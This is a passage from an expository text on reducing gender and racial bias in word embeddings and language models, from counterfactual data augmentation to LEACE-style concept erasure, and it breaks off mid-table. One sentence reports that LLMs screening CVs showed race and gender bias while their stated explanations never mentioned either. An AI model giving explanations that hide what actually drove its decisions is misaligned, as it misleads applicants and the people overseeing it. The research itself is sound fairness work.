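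Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) present a method for several groups at once in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. They use defining sets with one word for each group, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and remove a subspace with several dimensions. They measured the average cosine distance between such words and stereotyped attributes, where 1 means no association. For race, the distance rose from 0.892 to 0.925 after hard debiasing and to 0.985 after soft debiasing.

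This score averages over all groups, so it can hide differences between them. If "violent" were at a distance of 0.8 from one religion and 1.0 from another, the average would be 0.9, the same as if both distances were 0.9. Manzini and colleagues also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test. For the word "muslim", the correlation between an occupation's original lean and its neighbours fell from 0.86 to 0.71 after they removed three dimensions. For "jew", it fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Their word lists came from American studies and may not suit other countries.

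Non-binary gender is a problem for any method that relies on a single direction between "she" and "he". Suppose "he", "she" and "they" have gender components of −0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.13. With only one direction, the equalize formula keeps only whether each word's component is above or below the average. "She" and "they" are both above it, so they would receive identical vectors. A two-dimensional subspace allows three separate positions, but the developer still has to choose words that represent each identity and occur often enough to have reliable vectors.

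### Languages with grammatical gender

Every Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, and articles and many adjectives change to match. *Mesa* (table) therefore takes the same article, *la*, as *niña* (girl), although tables have no gender in the social sense. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) reports that grammatical gender affects word vectors in much the same way as social bias. According to *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020), grammatical gender has the stronger effect. Replacing each word in the training text with its dictionary form may weaken both effects.

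A direction calculated from pairs such as *niña* and *niño* (boy) mixes grammar with meaning. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) therefore uses two directions for Spanish and French, one grammatical and one semantic, and reports that combining two correction methods reduced the bias. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) studies the problem in newer models, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in.

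Bengali, by contrast, uses the same pronoun for men and women, so it has no equivalent of she–he. *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (Bansal, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) uses pairs such as son–daughter instead.

Hindi and Marathi have separate male and female words for some occupations. In *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*, Kirtane and Anand (2022) ranked these occupations by how closely the male forms matched male words, and again by how closely the female forms matched female words. The two rankings should agree if the embedding treats the sexes alike. In Marathi, the correlation between them fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after they projected the gender direction out of every word vector. "Partial projection", which then adds the same constant to every vector, raised it to 0.64.

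Kirtane and Anand suggest that partial projection works better because words such as "king" keep some of their gender. But the constant it adds is the same for every word, so it cannot restore a difference between "king" and "queen". The constant does pull the male and female averages towards the same point, which would make the rankings agree more closely even if the neutral words had kept all their other associations.

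## Balancing the text before embeddings are trained

"Nurse" ends up near "she" in an embedding because of the training text, so a developer can also change that text. Developers usually copy each sentence, swap the gendered words in the copy and train on both versions. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, call this counterfactual data augmentation. This method doesn't assume that gender lies along one direction, and it works for any model that learns from text.

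### Swapping one sentence

A program can swap gendered words by looking up each word of a sentence in a list of pairs, such as he–she and king–queen, and replacing any match with its partner. Some words have two possible partners. In "The nurse said her patient had thanked her," the first "her" is possessive and should become "his", while the second is an object and should become "him", which gives "The nurse said his patient had thanked him." To choose between the two, the program needs each word's part of speech. "His" causes the same problem because it can become "her" or "hers".

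If the training examples have labels, each copy keeps the label of the original. For a dataset D of texts x with labels y, and a swapping rule c, the new dataset is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}.

Suppose "nurse" occurs near "she" 80 times and near "he" 20 times. The copy reverses these counts, so "nurse" occurs near each pronoun 100 times in the combined text. The occupation no longer predicts the pronoun, much as reweighing made sex and label independent in a table. But "nurse" occurs near "caring" equally often in the original and the copy, say 60 times in each, so that association is as strong as before.

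### The problem of names

Swapping only the pronouns in "Mary said her patient had thanked her" gives "Mary said his patient had thanked him", where the pronouns no longer seem to refer to Mary. Lu and colleagues avoid this by leaving gendered words unchanged if they refer to someone with a name. The same rule stops "Queen Elizabeth" from becoming "King Elizabeth".

This exception leaves part of the bias in place. Suppose 100 sentences describe executives, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she", and half of each group name the person. Adding swapped copies balances the 50 sentences without names, but the other 50 appear twice, unchanged. The combined text has 130 sentences with "he" and 70 with "she", so the male share falls from 80% to 65% rather than to 50%.

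A test on a small language model fits this calculation. Lu and colleagues compared the probability the model gave each occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". Swapping every gendered word reduced the average difference by 85%, and the version with the exception for names and the grammatical corrections reduced it by 46%. Models trained with either version predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original model. The test favours crude swapping, though, because it measures only the difference between the pronouns and doesn't penalise errors that swapping introduces, such as "King Elizabeth".

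### Substitution and paired names

Copying a whole corpus makes almost every word occur an even number of times, which does not happen in natural text. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) instead swap all the gendered words in a document with a probability of one half, and keep only the resulting version. This "counterfactual data substitution" leaves the corpus at its original size, and "nurse" should then occur about 50 times near each pronoun. Swapping whole documents also keeps each person's gender consistent from one sentence to the next.

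The second change pairs first names too, using US Social Security records. The two names in a pair should be about equally common and about equally gendered. If the program matched names by frequency alone, it might pair "Taylor", which both men and women use, with "John", and a text about a man called Taylor would become a text about a man called John. If it matched names only by how gendered they are, it might pair the common "James" with the rare "Sybil". "Sybil" would then appear mostly in contexts taken from "James", and its embedding would resemble that of a male name.

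Hall Maudslay and colleagues pair the 2,500 most frequent male names with the 2,500 most frequent female names. They plot each name by how many people of its main gender and how many of the other gender have it, and an algorithm finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance between paired names. Another program checks whether words such as "Mark" and "Rose" are names in a particular sentence.

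They trained word2vec on news text and on Wikipedia, and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test on the 1,000 words that had been most gendered. Substitution with paired names reduced the purity of the clusters, a measure of how well they match gender, by 58% on news text and 39% on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing reduced purity by only 11% and 1%, even when it also used the name pairs, so the longer word list alone doesn't explain the difference.

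Swapping names probably helps because names are part of the shared context that keeps words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" together. It leaves words such as "caring" unchanged, which may be why a classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of the most gendered words on Wikipedia. Hall Maudslay and colleagues add that some remaining associations, such as the one between "engineer" and "car", may have little to do with gender and should stay.

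Hard debiasing did slightly better on direct associations. On news text, it reduced the WEAT score for career and family from 1.74 to 1.15, compared with 1.45 for substitution with names. But it also removed gender from words that are gendered by definition. On analogies such as boy–girl and nephew–niece, even the best version of hard debiasing raised the error rate on news text from 9.3% to 27.1%, whereas the swapping methods made fewer errors than the unaltered embedding.

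### WinoBias and pronoun resolution

Researchers can also use swapped text to train a system for a specific task. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied systems that work out which words refer to the same person in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Their test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations.

One WinoBias sentence reads "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him." The grammar shows that "him" refers to the housekeeper. In the American statistics behind the test, 2% of carpenters and 89% of housekeepers are women, so a system that relies on stereotypes may choose the carpenter. If "her" replaces "him", the stereotype leads to the right answer. Other sentences require knowledge of the world because the grammar doesn't settle who the pronoun refers to. An example would be "The lawyer hired the assistant because she had too much work", where "she"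 refers to the lawyer.

The systems had learned from OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated texts. More than 80% of the people its gendered pronouns refer to are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues replaced names with placeholders such as "E1", added a gender-swapped copy of the text, and replaced the word vectors with hard-debiased ones. The table shows a neural system's F1 scores, out of 100, before and after all three changes.

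| Sentences | Stereotype gives the right answer | Stereotype gives the wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge needed, before | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 |
| World knowledge needed, after | 62.4 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Grammar sufficient, before | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| Grammar sufficient, after | 78.4 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

Where the system needed world knowledge, its score fell about as much on stereotypical sentences as it rose on the others. Where grammar was enough, the gap closed almost entirely because the system made more mistakes on stereotypical sentences. Its score on OntoNotes fell only slightly, from 67.2 to 66.5.

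On sentences that need world knowledge in the development half of WinoBias, replacing names with placeholders reduced the gap from 26.6 points to 21.3. Adding swapped text reduced it to 5.9, and using debiased vectors instead reduced it to 7.9. All three changes together reduced it to 1.1.

Lu and colleagues found that swapping had a larger advantage when the system kept adjusting its word vectors while it learned the task. Debiasing the vectors before training reduced bias by only 15%, because the system learned the associations again from the text. Debiasing them after training reduced bias by 69% but lowered F1 by three points. Swapping the text reduced bias by 68% with almost no loss of F1. Combining swapping with debiasing after training overcorrected, so that the system favoured women.

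A drawback of the placeholders, as *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out, is that real texts contain real names, which are still associated with gender.

Researchers still use WinoBias to test current language models. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), a model identified the housekeeper in the carpenter sentence ten times out of ten. But models relied more on stereotypes when sentences contained errors typical of English learners. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on text with such errors reduced this increase, even without balancing the text by gender.

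### Where swapping fails

Swapping words from a list of pairs ignores context. The list that Lu and colleagues used pairs "bachelor" with "spinster", so a simple program would turn a Bachelor of Science into a Spinster of Science. It also pairs "governor" with "matron". A text about "her uterus" becomes one about "his uterus", because "uterus" has no male counterpart. In a medical application, a model trained on such text would learn false facts.

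Some pairs can even preserve a stereotype. The list pairs "manager" with "manageress", so "he is a manager" becomes "she is a manageress", and the copy adds no example of a woman called a manager. Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that this preserves a male reading of "manager", which has become a neutral word.

Non-binary gender and race are as hard to fit into pairs here as in hard debiasing. First names could stand in for race, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues expect that suitable pairs of names would be hard to find.

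In many languages, changing a noun's gender means changing other words too. To make the Spanish *el enfermero cansado* (the tired nurse) feminine, a program has to alter all three words, giving *la enfermera cansada*. Training data for translation are even harder to balance, because the sentences in both languages have to match. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) therefore swaps only the English sentence and has an existing system translate it. Any mistakes or biases of that system enter the new data.

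*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that augmentation essentially doubles the training data and that lists of pairs can be expensive to collect. Substitution adds no text, but the developer still has to retrain the model.

### Rewriting text for language models

A language model can replace the fixed list of pairs. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) trained a model, the "perturber", on 98,000 rewrites in which people had changed the demographic group of someone in a text. The perturber then rewrote the training text for a new language model, FairBERTa, which was fairer than a model trained on the original text and performed as well on other tasks.

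Few researchers can run such experiments, since training even BERT, a small model by current standards, takes more than 500 GPU-hours. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced this to about 30 by training a similar model on only 100 million words. They first checked that existing debiasing methods affected their model and BERT in similar ways. They then trained the model on texts altered in different ways and measured how often it gave stereotyped sentences a higher score than the alternatives.

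| Change to the training text | Bias | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add gender-swapped copies | Clearly lower | Lower at first, later almost normal |
| Add the same number of random copies | Slightly lower | Similar to swapped copies |
| Rewrite demographic references at random | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly higher |
| Rewrite toxic sentences with Llama 3.3 70B | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
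| Delete toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |

Across 16 standard language models, those with better language skills also showed more bias (a correlation of 0.75), so a method could appear to reduce bias just by making the model worse. The random copies, which control for this, slowed learning as much as the swapped ones but reduced bias much less, so most of the benefit came from the balance between genders. Similarly, deleting harmless sentences hurt performance as much as deleting the same number of toxic ones, but did not reduce bias as much.

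Random rewriting used the perturber from 2022, which can also make a person non-binary or change their race. It changed gender in 79% of the passages but race in only 6%, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method works for race.

Continuing to train an existing model on balanced text takes less computation than training one from scratch. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, did this with BERT and related models. They measured bias by how likely a model was to fill a gap in a sentence about a profession with "he" or "she". BERT's score fell from 1.27 to 0.08. This test is narrow because swapping gendered words balances exactly these pronouns, and the score doesn't capture stereotypes in words that have no counterpart of the other gender.

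Continued training on crude swaps can also damage a model. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then discarded the 30% of sentences for which the smaller target model had the highest uncertainty about meaning. The table shows the results for BERT, where a stereotype score of 50% is ideal.

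| | Prefers the stereotyped completion | Prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 60.0% | 79.9% |
| Plain swapping | 58.6% | 68.4% |
| Swapping and rewriting | 57.8% | 78.7% |

Rewriting repaired most of the damage, but neither method changed BERT's bias toward stereotypes much. When Parihar and colleagues trained the models further to predict occupations from biographies, rewriting reduced the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates no more than plain swapping did. The largest model they tested had about one billion parameters.

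*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a more cautious method. A language model first finds sentences that contain explicit stereotypes, and a separate step adds swapped copies using rules that preserve grammar and context.

### Filtering harmful text

Developers of large language models routinely filter their training text, and the experiment with toxic sentences suggests that this can reduce stereotypes. But filters can also remove text about the groups they should protect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods the reports describe. The filters reduced harmful content but made vulnerable groups even more underrepresented.

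Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show what share of all such mentions a filter would remove. But another of the filters, a list of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%).

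Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so filters may make fewer mistakes on ordinary text. Still, a blocklist cannot tell an insult from a neutral description that uses the same word.

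## Linear erasure of an attribute from text embeddings

Many developers start from a pretrained language model that turns each text into a vector. BERT, for example, turns a biography into 768 numbers. A developer can remove gender from these vectors without retraining the model, much as hard debiasing removes it from the vectors of single words.

Hard debiasing finds its gender direction from word pairs such as she–he, but whole texts do not come in such pairs. A biography can reveal gender through a pronoun or a mention of a husband or a women's college, and each clue may shift the text's vector differently. Newer methods therefore use examples labelled with the attribute to learn what to remove.

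In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) compared removing hand-picked and learned directions from GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier could still separate male-leaning from female-leaning words with 80.7% accuracy after they removed ten directions taken from pairs such as she–he, compared with 54.4% after they removed ten learned directions.

### Iterative nullspace projection

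The learned directions came from a method called iterative nullspace projection, which repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. It gives each vector x a score based on w · x, where w contains the classifier's weights.
2. Replace each vector with x − (w · x) w / ‖w‖², so that w · x becomes zero for everyone and the classifier is useless.

A new classifier may still predict the attribute from another direction, so the method continues until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

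Suppose four people have the vectors in this table. The first coordinate has the same values for women and men. The second equals the first plus 1 for women and the first minus 1 for men.

| | Original | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Woman B | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Man A | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Man B | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The best classifier subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives 1 for women and −1 for men. Removing that direction puts everyone on a diagonal line, but guessing "woman" for values above 1 is still right for three of the four people. A second round removes the diagonal and moves everyone to (0, 0). This hides gender but also erases the first coordinate, which revealed nothing about gender on its own.

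On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers in this way to remove gender from BERT's vectors. The root-mean-square gap between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points, while the accuracy of occupation predictions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Finding a single direction

The number of rounds led Ravfogel and colleagues to conclude in 2020 that dozens or hundreds of directions encode gender. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found that one is enough if the method chooses it well. They describe the choice as a game:

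min over θ, max over P: Σ ℓ(y_n, θ · P x_n).

The classifier's weights θ minimise the loss ℓ in predicting the attribute y_n, while the projection P, which removes a fixed number of directions, maximises it. Projections are hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The method, R-LACE, therefore also allows such averages during the search and alternates between small improvements to θ and to P.

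They compared the two methods on biographies, using BERT without further training. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for occupation | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 points |
| Nullspace projection, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 points |
| Nullspace projection, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 points |
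| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 points |

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy, but hiding gender does not always make decisions much fairer. When BERT had already been trained to predict occupations, removing one direction from its embeddings reduced accuracy at predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap between genders in occupation predictions fell only from 12.3 to 11.7 points.

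An even simpler method removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing this one direction from word vectors hid the attribute from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why a single step can be enough. They prove that embeddings are linearly guarded, meaning no linear classifier can predict the attribute from them better than a constant guess, if and only if every group has the same average vector. Equivalently, each number in the vector must have zero covariance with the attribute.

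If every group has the same average vector and the loss is convex, as it is in logistic regression, no linear score b + w · x can predict the group better than a constant. The score's average in a group is b + w · (the group's average vector), so every group has the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing everyone's score with their group's average never increases the expected loss, and here that replacement gives everyone the same score. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, logistic regression can improve on a constant guess by giving a little weight to the difference.

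The guarantee is about loss, so a linear rule may still be more accurate than guessing, as the threshold of 0.6 was in the earlier example with two prototypes.

### The LEACE formula

Many linear maps can equalise the averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

μ is the average vector. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and W⁺ reverses this. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the attribute after whitening. The formula subtracts the part of each vector that reveals the attribute.

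With two groups, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula becomes

r(x) = x − c × [c · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [c · Σ⁻¹c],

where c contains each coordinate's covariance with the attribute and points along the difference between the group averages.

For the four people above, let women be 1 and men −1. Then μ = (0, 0) and c = (0, 1). The rows of Σ are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and those of Σ⁻¹ are (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The numerator is therefore x₂ − x₁ and the denominator is 1, so

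r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (0, 1) × (x₂ − x₁) = (x₁, x₁).

| | Original | Removing the difference in averages | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman B | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man B | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 |

Simple projection and LEACE both hide gender completely here, but Belrose and colleagues use these four points to show why LEACE causes less damage. Simple projection sets the second coordinate to zero, while LEACE uses the first coordinate to restore the part of the second that had nothing to do with gender.

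LEACE needs the attribute only to calculate the map, so a developer can apply the map to new texts without knowing the author's or subject's gender. The guarantee that linear classifiers cannot recover the attribute is exact for the data used to calculate the map and approximate for new texts. Nonlinear classifiers can still recover it, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

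When a classifier predicted occupations from biographies, LEACE reduced the gap in true-positive rates between men and women from 19.8 to 8.4 points, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the new vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 15.8 points. The 15.8-point gap is the relevant one for pre-processing, because the classifier learns from the altered data. It can still use other features that differ between men and women in the same occupation.

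### When the task and the attribute are associated

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that a classifier might be unable to predict gender from the vectors across all biographies but still able to predict it among nurses. So they trained each classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation.

They also found that erasure lowers accuracy more when the attribute is associated with the task. They predicted whether tweets were positive or negative after removing information about the author's race. When each racial group had written half of the positive tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When one group had written 80% of them, the gap in true-positive rates between the groups fell from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

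In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if a yes-or-no task label is associated with a yes-or-no attribute, vectors that are linearly guarded over the whole population either lose their linear information about the task or still reveal the attribute among people with the same task label. They studied images, but the proof applies to vectors of any kind.

The main example is detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, where the attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of X-rays with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. If a linear score averages 1 for patients with pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube, its overall average is 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without. But linear guardedness requires these two overall averages to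 be equal.

Giving sick and healthy patients the same score would equalise the average scores of patients with and without a tube, but the score would no longer help with diagnosis. Lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77 would also equalise the averages. Patients with pneumothorax would then average 0.23 if they have a tube and 1 if they don't, so anyone who knows the diagnosis could use the score to infer whether a patient has a tube.

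In general, if a score differs by d between the two task labels and does not reveal the attribute within either label, its averages in the two groups differ by

(π₁ − π₀) × d,

where π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of positive task labels. As in the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, this is zero only if the shares are equal or d is zero. Removing nonlinear information too would not resolve the conflict. Vectors that are fully independent of the attribute, but still informative about the task, must reveal the attribute to someone who knows the task label.

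### Imputation and conditional leakage

He and colleagues distinguish two ways of inferring the attribute. Imputation uses only the attribute's association with the task label. For example, someone who knows that a patient has pneumothorax can guess without seeing the vector that the patient has a tube. Conditional leakage is the information about the attribute that the vector adds to the label, such as whatever distinguishes pneumothorax patients with a tube from those without one.

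Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, removes only conditional leakage. It calculates the covariance between the vector and the attribute separately for each task label, which gives two vectors, c₀ and c₁. The map is then

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_C W (x − μ),

where P_C keeps the directions of Wc₀ and Wc₁. The map removes at most two directions and is the same for everyone, so applying it to a new image does not require the diagnosis.

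TC-LEACE is designed to keep the association between the embeddings and the protected attribute that follows from the task label. This makes it closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity, and like equalized odds, it does not correct any prejudice in the labels.

### Results on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested both methods on image embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They measured predictions by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

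| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the vectors still revealed information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, because classifiers given both could detect tubes well among patients with the same diagnosis. A developer who compared only the AUROCs would miss this, since the vectors alone gave 0.804 and the diagnosis alone gives 0.886.

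TC-LEACE did not reduce this leakage further, but it lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 for LEACE. Neither method lowered a neural network's AUROC much.

The linear leakage after TC-LEACE comes largely from sampling error. Very few patients without pneumothorax had a tube, so the method estimated one of its directions from only about 100 examples. When He and colleagues calculated the maps on the same X-rays they used for testing, a linear classifier scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

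They repeated the comparison on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, classifiers still predicted the second attribute among people with the same value of the first, with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900. Most of this leakage was nonlinear.

On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped more when the attributes were more strongly associated. He and colleagues looked at the part of the lost task performance that came from comparing people with different values of the second attribute. Among the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss. Among the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

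### Keeping the covariance with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to protect the task while keeping linear guardedness over the whole population. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), looks for the matrix P that changes the vectors least under two conditions:

P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy.

The first condition removes all covariance with the attribute z, as in LEACE. The second preserves the covariance with the task label y.

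Suppose everyone in the four-person example has a favourable label except Man B. The covariances of the two coordinates with the label are then in the ratio 1 to 2. LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁), which changes this ratio, whereas SPLINCE turns it into (x₁, 2x₁), which preserves it. The average squared change is 2 with SPLINCE and 1 with LEACE.

Both results contain only the information in x₁, so a linear classifier trained on either can make the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove this in general for linear classifiers trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLINCE therefore makes a difference only if the developer uses regularisation or keeps an existing classifier. SPLINCE also faces the conflict that He and colleagues identified. Because it preserves the linear task signal, it must leave the attribute readable among people with the same label whenever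 the attribute and the label are associated.

In tests with regularisation, Holstege and colleagues predicted whether a biography described a professor. SPLINCE's accuracy advantage over LEACE was larger when gender was more strongly associated with the label in the training data.

They also edited the last layer of Llama models without retraining them. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the link between "plumber" and "he", but keep facts, such as the link between "waitress" and "she". The table shows how much a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means no effect.

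| | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual link than LEACE did, but in Llama 2 it made that link stronger than it was originally. Holstege and colleagues warn that the larger changes can distort the vectors and that the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

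### Removing race and gender inside language models

Each layer of a language model produces new vectors, so developers can also erase an attribute between layers. Belrose and colleagues do this from the first layer to the last, recalculating LEACE at each layer because every edit changes the vectors in later layers.

Karvonen and Marks (2025, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*) applied a related method to models that decided which job applicants to interview. They gave the models real CVs with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and told the models not to discriminate. In simple tests, these instructions almost eliminated differences by race and gender.

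The differences returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name, location and culture. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Any bias that appeared favoured Black and female applicants. The models' explanations for biased decisions never mentioned race or gender.

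Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models. For each layer, they calculated the difference between the average vectors for two groups, using a separate set of artificial examples. They divided each coordinate of this difference by its standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. The edit replaces each vector v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. If the groups average 3 and 1, for example, every vector moves to 2. The researchers chose the midpoint because moving everyone to zero had severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

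The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. It also worked when the CV had no name but mentioned a historically Black college, a clue that ordinary anonymisation would leave in place. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for Mistral Small and Gemma 2, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models.

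Earlier results were weaker. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed racial information from two smaller models and roughly halved the bias, but the edit worked poorly with differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks' directions, computed from artificial examples, did work on real CVs. However, their edit does not guarantee linear guardedness, because dividing by the standard deviations can make u point in a different direction from the difference between the group averages. They showed that decisions became more equal, which does not establish that race and gender became unreadable.

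This method is applied when the model is used, not before it is trained. The training data and the model's weights stay the same, and the edit has to run every time the model processes a CV. An employer also needs access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial services do not usually provide. The tests covered only Black and white, male and female applicants, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description.

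## Erasure that resists nonlinear classifiers

LEACE protects only against linear classifiers, because groups with the same average vector can still differ in other ways. Suppose equally many people have each of these four vectors:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the women | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The other women | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Half the men | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The other men | −1 | 1 | −1 |

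Women and men both average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged. But the product x₁ × x₂ is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn this rule. This is an XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, because the men are the people with exactly one positive number. The maths and language scores in the section on changing feature values had the same pattern.

### Linear erasure in a larger space

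One remedy is to add the product of the two coordinates as a third. Women then average (0, 0, 1) and men (0, 0, −1), so linear erasure can set the third coordinate to zero. Kernel methods add many such coordinates at once. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors that equals the dot product of their expanded versions, so a program never has to compute the expansions. For example, the kernel (x · y)² corresponds to all squares and pairwise products of the coordinates, and the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to infinitely many coordinates.

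In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended R-LACE's adversarial search to such spaces. They then had to turn the results back into ordinary vectors. In the example, erasure changes (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0), but no ordinary vector expands to (1, 1, 0), because the third number must be the product of the first two. They therefore trained a neural network to find ordinary vectors whose expansions are as close as possible to the erased ones.

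They removed gender from GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers with any of the kernels could predict gender from the vectors with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of new classifiers after erasure.

| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel and settings | Classifier with a different polynomial kernel | Neural network with one hidden layer |
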